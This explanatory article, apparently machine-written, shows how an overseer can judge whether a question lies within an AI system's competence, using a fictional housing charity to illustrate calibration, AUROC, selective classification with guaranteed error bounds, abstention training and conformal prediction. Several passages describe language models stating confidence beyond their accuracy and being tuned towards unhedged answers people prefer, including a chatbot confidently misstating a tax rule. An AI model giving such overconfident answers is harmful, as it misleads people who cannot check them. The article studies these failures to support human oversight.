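# How an overseer can tell whether a question falls inside an AI system's competence

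## What it means for a question to lie inside a system's competence

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions on almost any subject, but they answer some kinds far more reliably than others. Most people who consult them lack the expertise to check the answers, so they need another way to tell which questions a system answers reliably. Computer scientists, statisticians and psychologists have all worked on this problem, often with little reference to each other and with different words for the same things. Here, the *overseer* is the person or body that decides whether to rely on an answer.

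Suppose an adviser at a housing charity has no legal training and spends the day with tenants who want to know whether a landlord may keep a deposit, raise the rent or evict them. An AI assistant drafts an answer to each question. The charity keeps a file of 1,000 past questions with the assistant's answers. A solicitor has checked every answer and marked 800 right and 200 wrong.

The charity is fictional, but its situation is common. Citizens Advice offices in England use an assistant named Caddy, and supervisors check its drafts before advisers rely on them. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reports on its *Caddy* page that 80% of the drafts in an early trial needed no revision. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,000 questions on tenancy law in New South Wales. Two legal experts assessed an LLM's responses to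 300 of them, and about 82% of the answers from the simplest version of the system were right.

### Competence is relative

The assistant's overall accuracy of 80% does not settle whether a question about an eviction notice lies inside its competence. Suppose that, in the file, it got 285 of 300 questions right on deposits (95%), 255 of 300 on repairs (85%), 200 of 250 on rent (80%), and 60 of 150 on eviction (40%). The assistant would then be good at one part of the adviser's work, but its answers on eviction would do more harm than good.

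A definition has to make room for this. A system is competent at a kind of question K, in a configuration C, for a purpose that tolerates an error rate ε, if

P(correct answer | question of kind K, configuration C) ≥ 1 − ε.

The *competence boundary* separates the questions that meet this condition from those that do not. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a definition of similar form, in which a model has a capability if its average performance across a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly.

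The kind of question matters in practice as well as in the invented file. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90% accuracy "across all topics" for the British government's chatbot. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group then tried the chatbot on tax questions alone and found what looked like a lower rate, though on a much smaller sample (*The new GOV.UK chatbot*, 2026). Both findings can be correct, since accuracy on one topic can be lower than accuracy across all of them.

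*Configuration* means the model version together with its prompt, tools, settings and computing budget. Liang and colleagues ran one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in five configurations. The simplest committed a serious error, such as citing the wrong jurisdiction or stating a deadline without support, in 20.7% of responses. The most elaborate did so in 5.7%. It checked that the law it retrieved applied to the tenancy, compared its claims with the cited text, and could ask for a missing fact, decline or refer the tenant elsewhere. The solicitor's marks therefore describe the assistant as it was when it gave those answers, and a new prompt or an updated legal database may make them out of date. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists such changes among the things that can undermine an otherwise capable model.

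Only the overseer can decide what error rate is tolerable. The evaluation group METR measures AI agents by the length of the software tasks they can complete, counted in the time a human would need. No single length marks where an agent's ability stops, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives separate figures for a 50% and an 80% chance of success. An adviser might accept one error in twenty on where to find a form, but that is probably too many on the deadline for contesting an eviction, where a mistake can lead to the tenant losing their home.

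### Why a list of subjects will not do

Success varies within a subject, and even between attempts at the same question. This is one problem with listing the subjects the assistant can handle (deposits but not evictions), as the adviser would no doubt prefer. METR found that an agent running GPT-5, a model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. So the 95% on deposits could mean that the assistant always gets one deposit question in twenty wrong, or that it gets every deposit question wrong one time in twenty. Asking again may expose the second kind of error, but not the first, which the assistant will repeat.

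For this reason some researchers give each question its own probability of success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a question as within a model's capability only if that probability exceeds a threshold, which excludes lucky guesses. Researchers choose the threshold, and a different choice would move the boundary of a model's competence even if the model stayed the same. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues let models attempt each question five times. They required one success for open-ended mathematics but three for multiple-choice science, where guessing works better. Training can also move the boundary. When Yang and colleagues trained the models to predict which questions they could solve, the crudest training method cut the models' performance in mathematics to about a third of its former level.

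A system may also answer one question reliably and fail on a neighbouring one. The economist Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a system's knowledge to a bridge on pylons, with safe short spans and dangerous long ones. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But a walker covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users cannot see the pylons, and a test that counts every span once will understate the risk they meet.

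The obvious remedy is to define kinds of question more narrowly, but the charity then runs short of data. Suppose 12 of the 150 eviction questions concern lodgers, and the assistant got 11 of them right. That is 92%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 98%. A result for a narrower kind is more relevant to the adviser's question but rests on less evidence. If a kind contains only one question, a failure is, in the words of *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), "an observation rather than a diagnosis".

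### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether a particular answer is right depends on the law and the tenant's facts, and only someone who can check it can settle that. Whether the system is usually right on questions like this is a matter of frequency, which the solicitor can work out from the file. Asking whether the system "knows when it is wrong" is the usual shorthand for asking whether anything that comes with the answers, such as a confidence score, can be used to tell the wrong ones from the right ones.

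A good result on one of these does not guarantee a good result on the others. The assistant answered 95% of the deposit questions correctly, but that rate can't be used to identify the 15 it got wrong. The most accurate system also may not have the most trustworthy confidence scores. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

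Whether an answer counts as right depends on what the overseer checks. In Liang and colleagues' simplest configuration, 82.3% of answers matched the expected outcome, but only 58.7% of responses met all the criteria. A response could fail by reaching the correct conclusion from a law that did not apply, or by answering when it should have asked for a missing fact. A solicitor who marks only conclusions will therefore record a higher success rate than one who also checks the reasons.

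### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is any number attached to an answer that is meant to rise with its chance of being correct. It can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual frequency of correct answers. If a score is well calibrated, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The table shows three different scores that an assistant might have attached to the same ten answers, eight right and two wrong.

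| Answer | Solicitor's mark | Constant score | Graded score | Near-certain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | right | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | right | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | right | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | right | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | right | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| 7 | right | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| 8 | right | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| 9 | wrong | 80% | 60% | 99% |
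| 10 | wrong | 80% | 60% | 99% |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated, because it is always 80% and 80% of the answers are right. But it is useless for telling the right answers from the wrong ones, because any cut-off the adviser picks will pass all ten answers or none. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about any system that always reports its own average accuracy.

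The graded score is also perfectly calibrated, since all five answers at 100% are right and so are three of the five at 60%. But this score helps, because the adviser can use the five at 100% and send the other five to the solicitor, who will find both errors.

The near-certain score adapts an example from *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026). The score separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but its calibration is terrible because it gives 99% to answers that are always wrong. An adviser who took the scores at face value would act on all ten answers, but one who had compared past scores with the solicitor's marks would know to distrust anything below 100%.

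The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half. Eight right answers and two wrong ones make 16 pairs. The constant score ties on all of them, so its AUROC is 8/16 = 0.5, which is chance. The graded score ranks the right answer higher in 10 pairs and ties on 6, which gives 13/16, or about 0.81. The near-certain score ranks the right answer higher in all 16, which gives 1.

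For calibration the common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. With a bin for each distinct value, the constant and graded scores both have an ECE of 0, and the near-certain score has 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198. Something similar happens with real systems. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three confidence signals whose calibration errors all lie between 0.035 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. Yet the signal drawn from behavioural consensus had more than twice the resolution of the model's stated confidence, resolution being the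 extent to which accuracy differs between high-scoring and low-scoring answers.

Calibration also depends on which questions go into the pool. A constant 80% is exactly right over the charity's whole file but 40 points too high over the eviction questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard material and underconfident on the easiest.

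AUROC has its own weakness when an overseer uses it to compare systems. Servajean and Servajean point out that an agent that is better at the task also has more information to judge its answers with, so a higher AUROC may reflect skill at the task rather than at self-assessment. They recommend meta-d′, a measure from psychology that corrects for this, though its standard form applies only to questions with two possible answers.

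All these figures describe past questions. *Distribution shift* occurs when the questions or conditions in which a system is used differ from those in which its reliability was measured, for example because a new tenancy law comes into force or the charity opens an office in a town with different problems. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) reports such differences in real chatbot traffic between time periods, user groups and places.

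### Why the usual rules of thumb are weak

People can usually judge one another's competence without checking every claim, because in people vocabulary and knowledge tend to develop together. A solicitor who talks easily about break clauses, for example, has probably spent years working on leases. But an LLM learns to write fluently about everything, including subjects on which its training data were thin or mistaken. Its fluency, much like the constant score in the table, therefore does little to distinguish the questions it can answer reliably from those it can't.

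Success on harder questions is also a poor guide to competence on easier ones, because LLMs do not acquire skills in the order people do. People learn the easy part on the way to the hard part, so someone who can draft an appeal can almost certainly fill in the form that goes with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes LLMs' performance as "jagged": systems that excel at complex tasks still invent citations, and irrelevant details in a maths problem can lead them to wrong answers.

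A human adviser's confident tone is some evidence that the advice is right, because advisers lose standing when they are sure and wrong. An LLM faces no such penalty, and training may even push it towards sounding confident. Steyvers and Peters note that developers tune models towards the answers people prefer, and people prefer answers without hedging. When LITRG asked GOV.UK Chat whether giving a house to a sister would incur capital gains tax, the chatbot replied that it would not. It left out the rule that a gift generally counts as a sale at market value, so tax may well be due. A reader who did not already know the rule had no reason to doubt the reply. Such cues still have some use, since an answer that contradicts itself deserves suspicion, but a smooth delivery is very weak grounds for trusting an answer.

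### The competing proposals

Researchers have proposed several replacements for these rules of thumb. Selective classification has the system answer only when its confidence score exceeds a threshold and pass every other question to a person. Conformal prediction uses past questions with checked answers to build a set of candidate answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. Out-of-distribution detection flags questions that look unlike those used to train or test the system. Some researchers would ask the system itself, because they think a model's statements or internal states carry usable information about what it does not know. Others distrust such self-reports and would measure the system's abilities externally, then compare them with the demands of each question. Proponents of capability elicitation argue that a measured limit means little until evaluators have tried to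 draw out the system's best performance with better prompts, more tools, extra computation or further training.

They disagree about three things. The first is whether reliability measured on one set of questions, with one version of a system, still holds when the questions or the system change. The second is what could replace the solicitor when a question is too hard for anyone to check. The third is whether an overseer with no legal training, like the housing adviser, can make good use of a score, a guarantee or a warning.

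## Answering only above a confidence threshold: selective classification

Selective classification is the oldest of these proposals. The assistant attaches a confidence score to each draft, and the charity sets a threshold. The adviser uses drafts that score above the threshold and sends every other question to the solicitor. The adviser does not need to judge whether a draft gets eviction law right, because the solicitor has already marked the 1,000 past answers. Comparing those marks with the scores shows how often the answers above any given threshold were right.

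Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use the score only to rank answers, and a higher score should mean a better chance of being right. The score therefore does not have to be a believable probability, and even the near-certain score in the earlier table would work, despite its terrible calibration.

### Chow's rule

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out where the threshold should lie in a 1957 paper on machines that recognise printed characters, and returned to the subject in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs C_e, and a refusal costs C_r, which for the charity is the solicitor's time. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_e. Answering is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_e < C_r, which rearranges to

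p > 1 − C_r / C_e.

If the solicitor's time costs £20 and a wrong answer about a form costs £80 to put right, the assistant should answer when p is above 75%. If a wrong eviction deadline costs the tenant £2,000, the threshold rises to 99%, so one assistant may need several thresholds. If a refusal costs more than an error, the assistant should always answer.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) turns the same rule into a scoring scheme for language models. With a threshold of τ, a right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ, so answering scores higher than abstaining, on average, exactly when p is greater than τ.

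Chow's rule needs the true value of p, which the charity does not have. A classifier's highest class probability is the best possible score if it is calibrated, as Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, but it often isn't calibrated. The rule also needs the two costs, and Geifman and El-Yaniv doubt that people can usually put sensible figures on them, for example when a self-driving system hands control back to the driver. They therefore fix a tolerable error rate and look for the threshold that allows the most answers within it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model, as opposed to Chow's cost-based one.

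### Answer rate and selective risk

The standard definitions come from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Let f be the system that produces answers, and let g(x) be 1 if the system releases its answer to question x and 0 if it withholds it. Let ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

answer rate = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) × g(X)] / E[g(X)],

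where Y is the correct answer and E is the average over all the questions the system might receive. The answer rate, which they call coverage, is the share of questions that get an answer. The selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose the charity's scores run from 0 to 100 and the file looks like this:

| Threshold | Answers released | Wrong | Answer rate | Selective risk |
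|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| 50 | 800 | 88 | 80% | 11% |
| 70 | 600 | 30 | 60% | 5% |
| 85 | 400 | 6 | 40% | 1.5% |
| 95 | 299 | 0 | 29.9% | 0% |

Plotting selective risk against answer rate gives a risk-coverage curve, and each row of the table is a point on it. Real scores give curves between two extremes. A useless score would give a flat line at 20%, because withholding answers at random doesn't change the error rate. A perfect score would keep the risk at zero until the assistant had released all 800 right answers, after which the risk would rise. At an answer rate of 90%, for example, 100 of the 900 released answers would be wrong, or 11%.

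Researchers often summarise the curve by the area beneath it, where smaller is better. But the charity will work at only one point on the curve, and a score with a smaller area may still be worse at that point.

El-Yaniv and Wiener asked whether a system could answer some questions with no risk of error, in the idealised case where one of its candidate rules classifies everything correctly. It can if the list of candidate rules is finite, by keeping every rule that fits the past examples and answering only where all of those rules agree. There may be no such guarantee when the list is infinite. They construct a case in which any learner that had to be certain of never making an error would refuse every question.

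### A threshold with a guarantee

At a threshold of 70, the table shows 30 errors in 600, which matches the 5% error rate the charity might tolerate. The true error rate could be higher than the rate in this file, so the charity needs an upper limit on the true rate that accounts for chance.

The simplest case is the last row of the table, with 299 answers and no errors. If the true error rate above that threshold were b, the chance of getting all 299 right would be (1 − b)^299. With b at 1%, that is 0.99^299, or 4.95%. Anyone who claims that the true error rate is below 1% after seeing such a run will therefore make a false claim less than 5% of the time, which is what 95% confidence means here. A run of 298 would be slightly too short to support the claim. A single error among the 299 would raise the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the charity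 would need almost 3,000 answers without an error.

When there are some errors, the limit b is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ, summed from j = 0 to k,

where n is the number of released answers, k the number of wrong ones, C(n, j) the number of ways to choose j answers from n, and δ the accepted chance of a false claim. In words, b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have only a δ chance of occurring. For 30 errors in 600 answers and δ = 5%, b is about 6.7%, so a threshold of 70 does not meet the charity's target after all.

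Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm uses this bound to search for the best threshold. It takes a system that is already trained, a confidence score, a target error rate, a value for δ and a set of checked answers, and works as follows:

1. Sort the checked answers by score.
2. Try the threshold halfway along the list, and count the answers above it and the errors among them.
3. Compute the upper limit b, using δ divided by the number of rounds in the search.
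4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold to let more answers through. Otherwise raise it.
5. Repeat from the middle of the remaining range, then report the final threshold with its limit.

The charity's 1,000 answers require ten rounds, so with δ = 5% each round uses 0.5%. Suppose the target is 5%. The first trial releases the 500 highest-scoring answers. If 15 of them are wrong, the limit is 5.6%, which is above the target, so the threshold has to rise. The next trial releases 250 answers. If none are wrong, the limit is 2.1%, so the threshold can come down to release 375. If four of those are wrong, the limit is 3.3%, and the threshold comes down again. If the score ranks answers badly, the final limit can be far from the target, so the overseer should check the limit as well as the threshold.

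Step 3 divides by ten because the algorithm tests ten thresholds on the same file. Without the division, each test would have up to a 5% chance of producing a limit that is too low, because the answers above that threshold happened to include unusually few errors. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such limit could be about 40%. The search also favours thresholds that pass, which makes it more likely to select one whose limit is too low. Dividing by ten reduces the chance for each test to at most 0.5%, so the chance that any of the ten limits is too low is at most 5%, however much the tests overlap. In the example, the limit for 15 errors in 500 would have been 4.6% without the correction, and the first threshold would have passed.

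The same goes for the run of 299. The 1% limit holds if the charity chose the threshold of 95 before seeing the marks. If it picked that threshold as the best of ten, the limit rises to about 1.8%, and the charity would need 528 answers without an error to bring it below 1%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on image classifiers, with δ set at 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, their network was about 93.5% accurate. With a target error rate of 1%, it classified 79% of the test pictures and got 0.9% of those wrong. On the harder CIFAR-100, with a 2% target, it classified only 21%. The limits held on fresh pictures in every test, but those pictures came from the same source as the checked ones, as the guarantee requires.

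### Guarantees for language models

Language models have no single obvious confidence score, and researchers have proposed many. A common choice is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, used it to set guaranteed thresholds for seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They split each set of questions in half at random, chose the threshold on one half, measured the error rate on the other, and repeated this 100 times.

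The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, got 16.8% of CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, wrong when it answered every question. With a target error rate of 5%, it answered 66% of the questions and got 4.4% of those wrong. Vicuna-7B got 41% wrong when it answered everything, and no split produced a threshold that met the target. This failure is useful to an overseer because the procedure returns no threshold when the system and its score cannot support the requested error rate.

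The choice of bound also affects how many questions the system can answer. Dong and Shinnou compared the exact limit described above with Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula that adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed error rate. For 299 answers without an error, Hoeffding's limit is 7.1%, while the exact limit is 1%. With Hoeffding's formula, no threshold qualified for Qwen2.5-14B in 19 of the 100 splits, and the model answered only 45% of the questions in the rest.

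However, their guarantee counts a run that finds no threshold as a success, so it ensures little about the runs that do find one when those are rare. Vicuna-13B met the 5% target in only 14 splits, and in those its error rate on the other half of the data averaged 5.5%. The proof also covers a stricter procedure than the one they ran, in which they fix K thresholds in advance and divide δ by K. In the experiments they left δ undivided because the error rate changes almost steadily with the threshold. The measured error rates mostly stayed below target anyway, but an overseer who wants the guarantee should divide δ by K.

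The guarantee also depends on how answers were marked. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if a program rated it similar enough to the reference answer. Limiting errors to 5% by that measure does not guarantee that a solicitor would find so few.

A bigger problem is that semantic entropy cannot catch an error the model makes every time. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on general and medical questions. Qwen3 4B answered many TriviaQA questions consistently, so their entropy was at or near zero, but some of those answers were wrong. No entropy threshold can separate these errors from correct answers with equally low entropy. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, entropy-based scores could not bring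 the error rate down to 15% unless the model refused nearly every question. When the researchers tuned a threshold to a stricter target, the error rate on new questions was well above that target.

Their remedy was to add a correctness probe, a small classifier trained on marked answers to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer will be right. The combined score usually did better than entropy alone, though not reliably on the hardest medical set, where the probe was difficult to calibrate. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe for Llama 3.2 3B (0.88 against 0.81), but the probe had the higher AUROC for Qwen3 4B (0.89 against 0.84). The charity would have to test which score works for its own assistant, and larger models may behave differently from these small ones.

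### Should the model learn to abstain?

Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know" itself instead of filtering its finished answers. TruthRL, for example, gives the model a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Its supporters can point to good results, and it seems reasonable that a model that learns the limits of its knowledge would do better than one with a filter added afterwards.

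Comparing the two approaches fairly is difficult because a model can lower its error rate just by answering fewer questions. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the filter's threshold so that both approaches answered the same share of questions. They tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. TruthRL with its default reward had an average error rate of 26.9%, compared with 31.3% for a semantic entropy filter on the model without TruthRL training.

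They then asked where the advantage came from. At answer rate c, selective risk splits exactly into

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. G_ans is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of answers released. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. At the charity's threshold of 70, the assistant withholds 400 answers, of which 170 are wrong, so G_dis is 42.5%. The filter doesn't change any answers, so G_ans is 0. The formula gives 0.333 − 0 − 0.667 × 0.425 = 0.05, which matches the table.

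TruthRL and the semantic entropy filter scored almost the same on G_dis, at 84.3% and 84.6%, while a cruder filter based on the probabilities the model gave its own words scored only 59.5%. TruthRL's lead over the better filter came from G_ans, which averaged 5.1%. Training had improved both the model's answers and its choice of when to decline, but a good filter could match it on the second. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the same models for accuracy alone and added a filter. With a correctness probe as the score, this combination had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's. Compared with two other abstention methods, its error rate was 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points lower than UCPO's.

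The 1.5-point average lead is less reliable than it sounds because it came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where the combination led TruthRL by 5 points. TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models, and the combination won 17 of the 27 comparisons overall. The difference in control seems more reliable. An overseer can move a filter's threshold at any time, but retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed its answer rate by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

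Terven and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Qwen3-14B. They compared a filter based on the model's own judgement of its answer, a separately trained selector that predicts whether an answer is right, and four versions of reinforcement learning. On TriviaQA, the model answered 30.9% of questions with the selector and had an error rate of 14.5%, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% with the filter. All four reinforcement-learning versions scored below the filter on the p − τ scheme, but each was trained on 504 questions and the selector on 2,000, so this result is little evidence of what longer training could do. On a second set of questions, even the selector scored worse than a system that never answers.

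They also describe one reason such training may fail. The method rewards each response by how much better it scores than other responses to the same question. If every sampled response attempts an answer, a higher penalty for errors lowers all the scores by the same amount, without changing the differences between them. The model then learns nothing from the higher penalty until it happens to abstain.

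An easier option is to put the payoffs in the prompt. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4, and added some principles about honesty. By Chow's reasoning, a model that followed those payoffs would answer when its probability of being right, p, satisfied p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or p > 70%. At similar answer rates, the prompt did better than a threshold on stated confidence for two of three models. For GPT-5 mini the threshold did better, with 32.3% of answers wrong against 35.5% for the prompt. Simply telling a model to say "I don't know" when unsure had much less predictable results. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%.

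A filter seems the better choice for the charity for now, because the charity can set different thresholds for forms and evictions without retraining anything. A guarantee is still possible with a model trained to abstain. The solicitor can mark the answers the model gives and apply the same bound, without correcting for multiple thresholds because there is only one to test.

### When a threshold makes some answers worse

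Every guarantee so far concerns the average over all released answers, so the error rate for one group of questions can be much higher. Suppose that 30 of the 600 answers above the threshold of 70 are about eviction, and that 21 of those are wrong. The overall error rate is still 5%. But the assistant got 40% of eviction questions right without the threshold and gets only 30% right above it, so an adviser who relied on the threshold would get less accurate answers about evictions than one who never used it.

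This happens in real systems. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested classifiers on five sets of photographs, X-rays and texts that contained misleading shortcuts. In the chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often had a chest tube, so a model could learn to look for the tube. It would then miss patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be still untreated.

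A higher threshold raised average accuracy on all five sets. On CelebA, where the task was to judge hair colour, with gender as the shortcut, it lowered accuracy for the worst-served group. On three other sets, including the X-rays, that group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, accuracy rose for every group, but unequally. When the classifier answered half the questions instead of all, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

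Jones and colleagues explain this using the margin, which is the confidence score if an answer is right and minus that score if it is wrong. A threshold of τ removes every answer with a margin between −τ and τ. If a group's margins form a bell curve centred above zero, this band contains a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, so removing it improves accuracy. If the centre is below zero, the band contains a larger share of the right answers, and removing it leaves the confident errors. They prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves that includes the normal distribution, accuracy rises with the threshold if the group's accuracy without one is at least 50%, and falls if it is lower. Accuracy on the charity's eviction questions starts at 40%, so raising the threshold would reduce it further if their margins follow such a curve.

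A group with accuracy above 50% can still fall further behind other groups. Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with an imaginary one that released the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them without regard to group. The real classifiers did worse than the imaginary ones on the group with the lowest accuracy.

One repair that has been tested is to train the model with group DRO, which reduces the loss on whichever group is doing worst instead of the average loss. The resulting models were about equally accurate across groups when they answered every question, and raising the threshold then improved accuracy for every group. But this method requires group labels for the training data and access to the training, and a charity that rents its assistant from a software company has neither.

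It could instead set a separate threshold for eviction, but the file is too small for that to help much. The assistant answered only 60 eviction questions correctly. Even if a perfect confidence score placed all 60 above the threshold and every error below it, the upper limit on the error rate would be 4.9% for a threshold chosen in advance, and 8.1% after correcting for a search over thresholds. Sending every eviction question to the solicitor is safer. It spares tenants the confident errors, but the people at risk of losing their homes then wait longest for an answer. Jones and colleagues do not settle how to weigh such unequal answer rates against unequal accuracy.

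## Attaching a guarantee to a set of answers: conformal prediction

A confidence filter can only release an answer or withhold it. Often the assistant has narrowed the answer down to two or three possibilities, which an adviser could also use. Conformal prediction returns a set of candidate answers, with a guarantee on how often such sets contain the right one. That frequency is the *hit rate*, which statisticians call coverage.

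Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out conformal prediction in a 2005 book. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents it as a way to turn any rough measure of uncertainty, from any model, into a rigorous one. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes error bounds that require no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. If these claims are right, the charity needs only a modest number of checked questions, and doesn't have to understand its assistant or trust its confidence scores.

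### The method step by step

Much housing advice depends on what kind of agreement a person has. Suppose the assistant reads the tenant's account and gives a probability to each of five kinds: assured (most private tenants), secure (most council tenants), regulated, lodger, and other. The solicitor has settled the right answer for 99 past cases, which form the *calibration set*. The charity will accept a 10% error rate. The usual version of the method, split conformal prediction, keeps these cases separate from the data used to train the model, and works as follows:

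1. Choose a score that is high when the assistant is badly wrong. A common choice is 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer.
2. Compute this score for each of the 99 checked cases.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general, with n checked cases and a tolerated error rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, compute the score that each option would have if it were the right answer, and put every option at or below the cut-off into the set.

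If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every option to which the assistant gives a probability of at least 15%. Three tenants might then get these sets:

| Tenant | Assured | Lodger | Secure | Regulated | Other | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 0% | assured |
| B | 70% | 20% | 6% | 3% | 1% | assured, lodger |
| C | 35% | 30% | 18% | 12% | 5% | assured, lodger, secure |

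### Why the guarantee holds

The proof requires only *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 99 checked cases and the new one is equally likely. Random draws from the same stream of tenants satisfy this assumption.

Now add the new case's score to the other 99. Nobody knows this score yet, because nobody knows the right answer. But if every order is equally probable, the new score is as likely to be the smallest of the 100 as the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. When it is, at most 89 of the old scores lie below it, so it cannot exceed the 90th smallest old score, which is the cut-off. The right answer is then in the set. Ties can only raise the hit rate, and without ties the general result is

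1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the right answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

This argument holds regardless of how the assistant works or how good its probabilities are, but poor scores lead to larger sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, each set would be a random selection of options, just large enough to include the right one 90% of the time.

The guarantee also holds for very small calibration sets, though it may be useless. With eight checked cases, the position in step 3 is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9. There is no ninth score, so the cut-off is infinite and every set has to list all five options. A finite cut-off requires at least nine checked cases for a 10% error rate and at least 99 for a 1% error rate.

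Exchangeability is easy to assume but can be hard to ensure. It fails if the solicitor checked only the simpler cases, or if the law has changed since. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that language models' sets then often contain the right answer at a lower rate than promised.

### How much the hit rate varies

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the charity might have drawn. It has only one, and the cut-off from that set may have a true hit rate above or below 90%. Vovk showed that this rate follows a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For 99 cases and a 10% error rate, that is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. So 46% of calibration sets would give a true hit rate below 90%, and 6% would give one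 below 85%. With 1,000 checked cases, the rate is typically between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about that many cases for most purposes.

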